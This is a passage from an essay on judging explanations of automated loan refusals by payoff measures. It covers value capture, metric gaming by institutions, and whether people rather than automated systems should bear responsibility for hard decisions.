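In practice, a bank might keep the purposes it can calculate and neglect the rest. Suppose it judges explanations by the average gain to refused applicants. The €46 gain comes entirely from the 170 people who see an unfamiliar entry. If the bank could predict who they would be, it could stop explaining anything to the other 830 without lowering its score.

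*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how this happens to people and institutions. Value capture occurs when someone with rich or still developing values adopts a simplified version of them from outside, often a number, and lets it dominate her decisions without adapting it to her own situation. Nguyen's main example is a magazine's ranking of American law schools. According to the sociologists he cites, students used to compare schools with different missions, such as legal research or serving the local community, and had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the ranking appeared, most students aimed for the highest-ranked school they could get into.

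Nguyen objects to some uses of simple measures but accepts what he calls controlled use. For example, someone who wants to be healthier can count her steps for a few months, ask whether she feels better, and stop counting if she doesn't. Hullman's advice fits the idea of controlled use, since she calls decision theory "a method, not a description of total reality" and wants analysts to look at a problem in several ways.

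However, a careful analyst cannot control what other people do with her numbers. The United Nations committee behind the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, published it with a long report on how much it oversimplified. Governments largely ignored the report and tried to improve their rank. Comparing several payoff functions would not prevent this if all of them left out the same thing. Every payoff in the appeal example is in euros, so changing the weights would not reveal that 830 people had stopped receiving reasons.

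Without formal measures, assumptions can go unstated, which is the risk Hullman points out. A bank that claims to "respect its applicants", but never tests whether it does, could send them useless letters for years. One commenter on her post had helped to schedule salmon fishing in British Columbia, where a critic called the model worthless because nobody could measure the fish populations. The commenter replied that without a model the critic was guessing even more. Another commenter warned that technical analysis often disguises decisions already made to suit some interest group. Writing down the payoffs gives some protection against this, but only if outsiders can see and question them.

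Hullman's claim that every evaluation assumes a decision problem is still doubtful. Someone who says the bank should have told Ana why it refused her, whatever the consequences, is judging the bank by a duty. An analyst can represent that duty as a large payoff for explaining, but the speaker need not have assumed any payoff. When a philosopher of science questioned the claim in the comments, Hullman agreed that the claim showed how hard she finds it not to see everything as a decision problem.

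### Decision-makers who should feel responsible

The longest exchange about values in the post's comments began with Dale, who accepts that analysts can often write down a suitable payoff function and that AI will often decide better than people. Dale still wants people to make some of the hard decisions in which somebody loses, because whoever decides should feel the consequences and answer for them. In Dale's example, a government must decide which families get help paying for health insurance. If an automated system sets the income limit, it becomes unclear who is responsible to the families who lose their subsidy.

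Hullman replied that feeling the impact of a decision may be part of the job in professions such as medical care, but that there will be difficult trade-offs with efficiency and with reducing harm across a population. She added that many organisations already make decisions by bureaucratic rules, so introducing AI may not change much. Dale agreed that many organisations decide this way but did not find it reassuring. Dale also said that responsibility matters for its own sake, and that better decisions would only be a possible side effect.

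A payoff based only on what happens to the families would leave this out. But payoffs can also depend on how someone reaches a decision. In the same discussion, Gelman makes this point about people who dislike gambling itself, whatever the odds. An analyst could give extra value to decisions made by a responsible person, then ask Dale how many more families could wrongly lose help under human decision-making before automation became the better choice. Dale might reasonably refuse to name a number, but a government that has to choose between the two systems still accepts some such trade-off, whether or not anyone calculates it.

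Explanations matter here because an official who sees only "refuse" on a screen can hardly answer for reasons she does not know. A written rationale might help her take responsibility, or it might give her an excuse to avoid it. Researchers could test which happens.

### What more evidence could settle

One way to tell whether a dispute is about measurement or about values is to imagine that both sides agree on all the facts and ask whether they would still disagree. Most of the disputes about Ana's loan contain some of each:

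| Dispute | What evidence could show | What people could still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Should the bank explain its refusals? | How many errors applicants find and how many appeals succeed | How to weigh applicants' gains against the bank's costs |
| Is the rule about seasonal work acceptable? | Whether seasonal workers default more often | Whether it is fair to refuse them for that reason |
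| Will a measure of good explanations do harm? | What the bank stops doing after it adopts the measure | Whether the clearer target is worth the loss |
| Should a person make the final decision? | Whether people who feel responsible decide better | Whether a person should decide even if the results are worse |

The dispute over whether reasons matter when they change nothing is almost entirely about values. Researchers could ask applicants whom a bank has refused how much they would pay to know why, and the average might be €5. That would measure how much applicants want reasons, but the bank could owe reasons even to someone who would pay nothing for them. Someone whom institutions have always refused without explanation, for example, might not think to ask for one.
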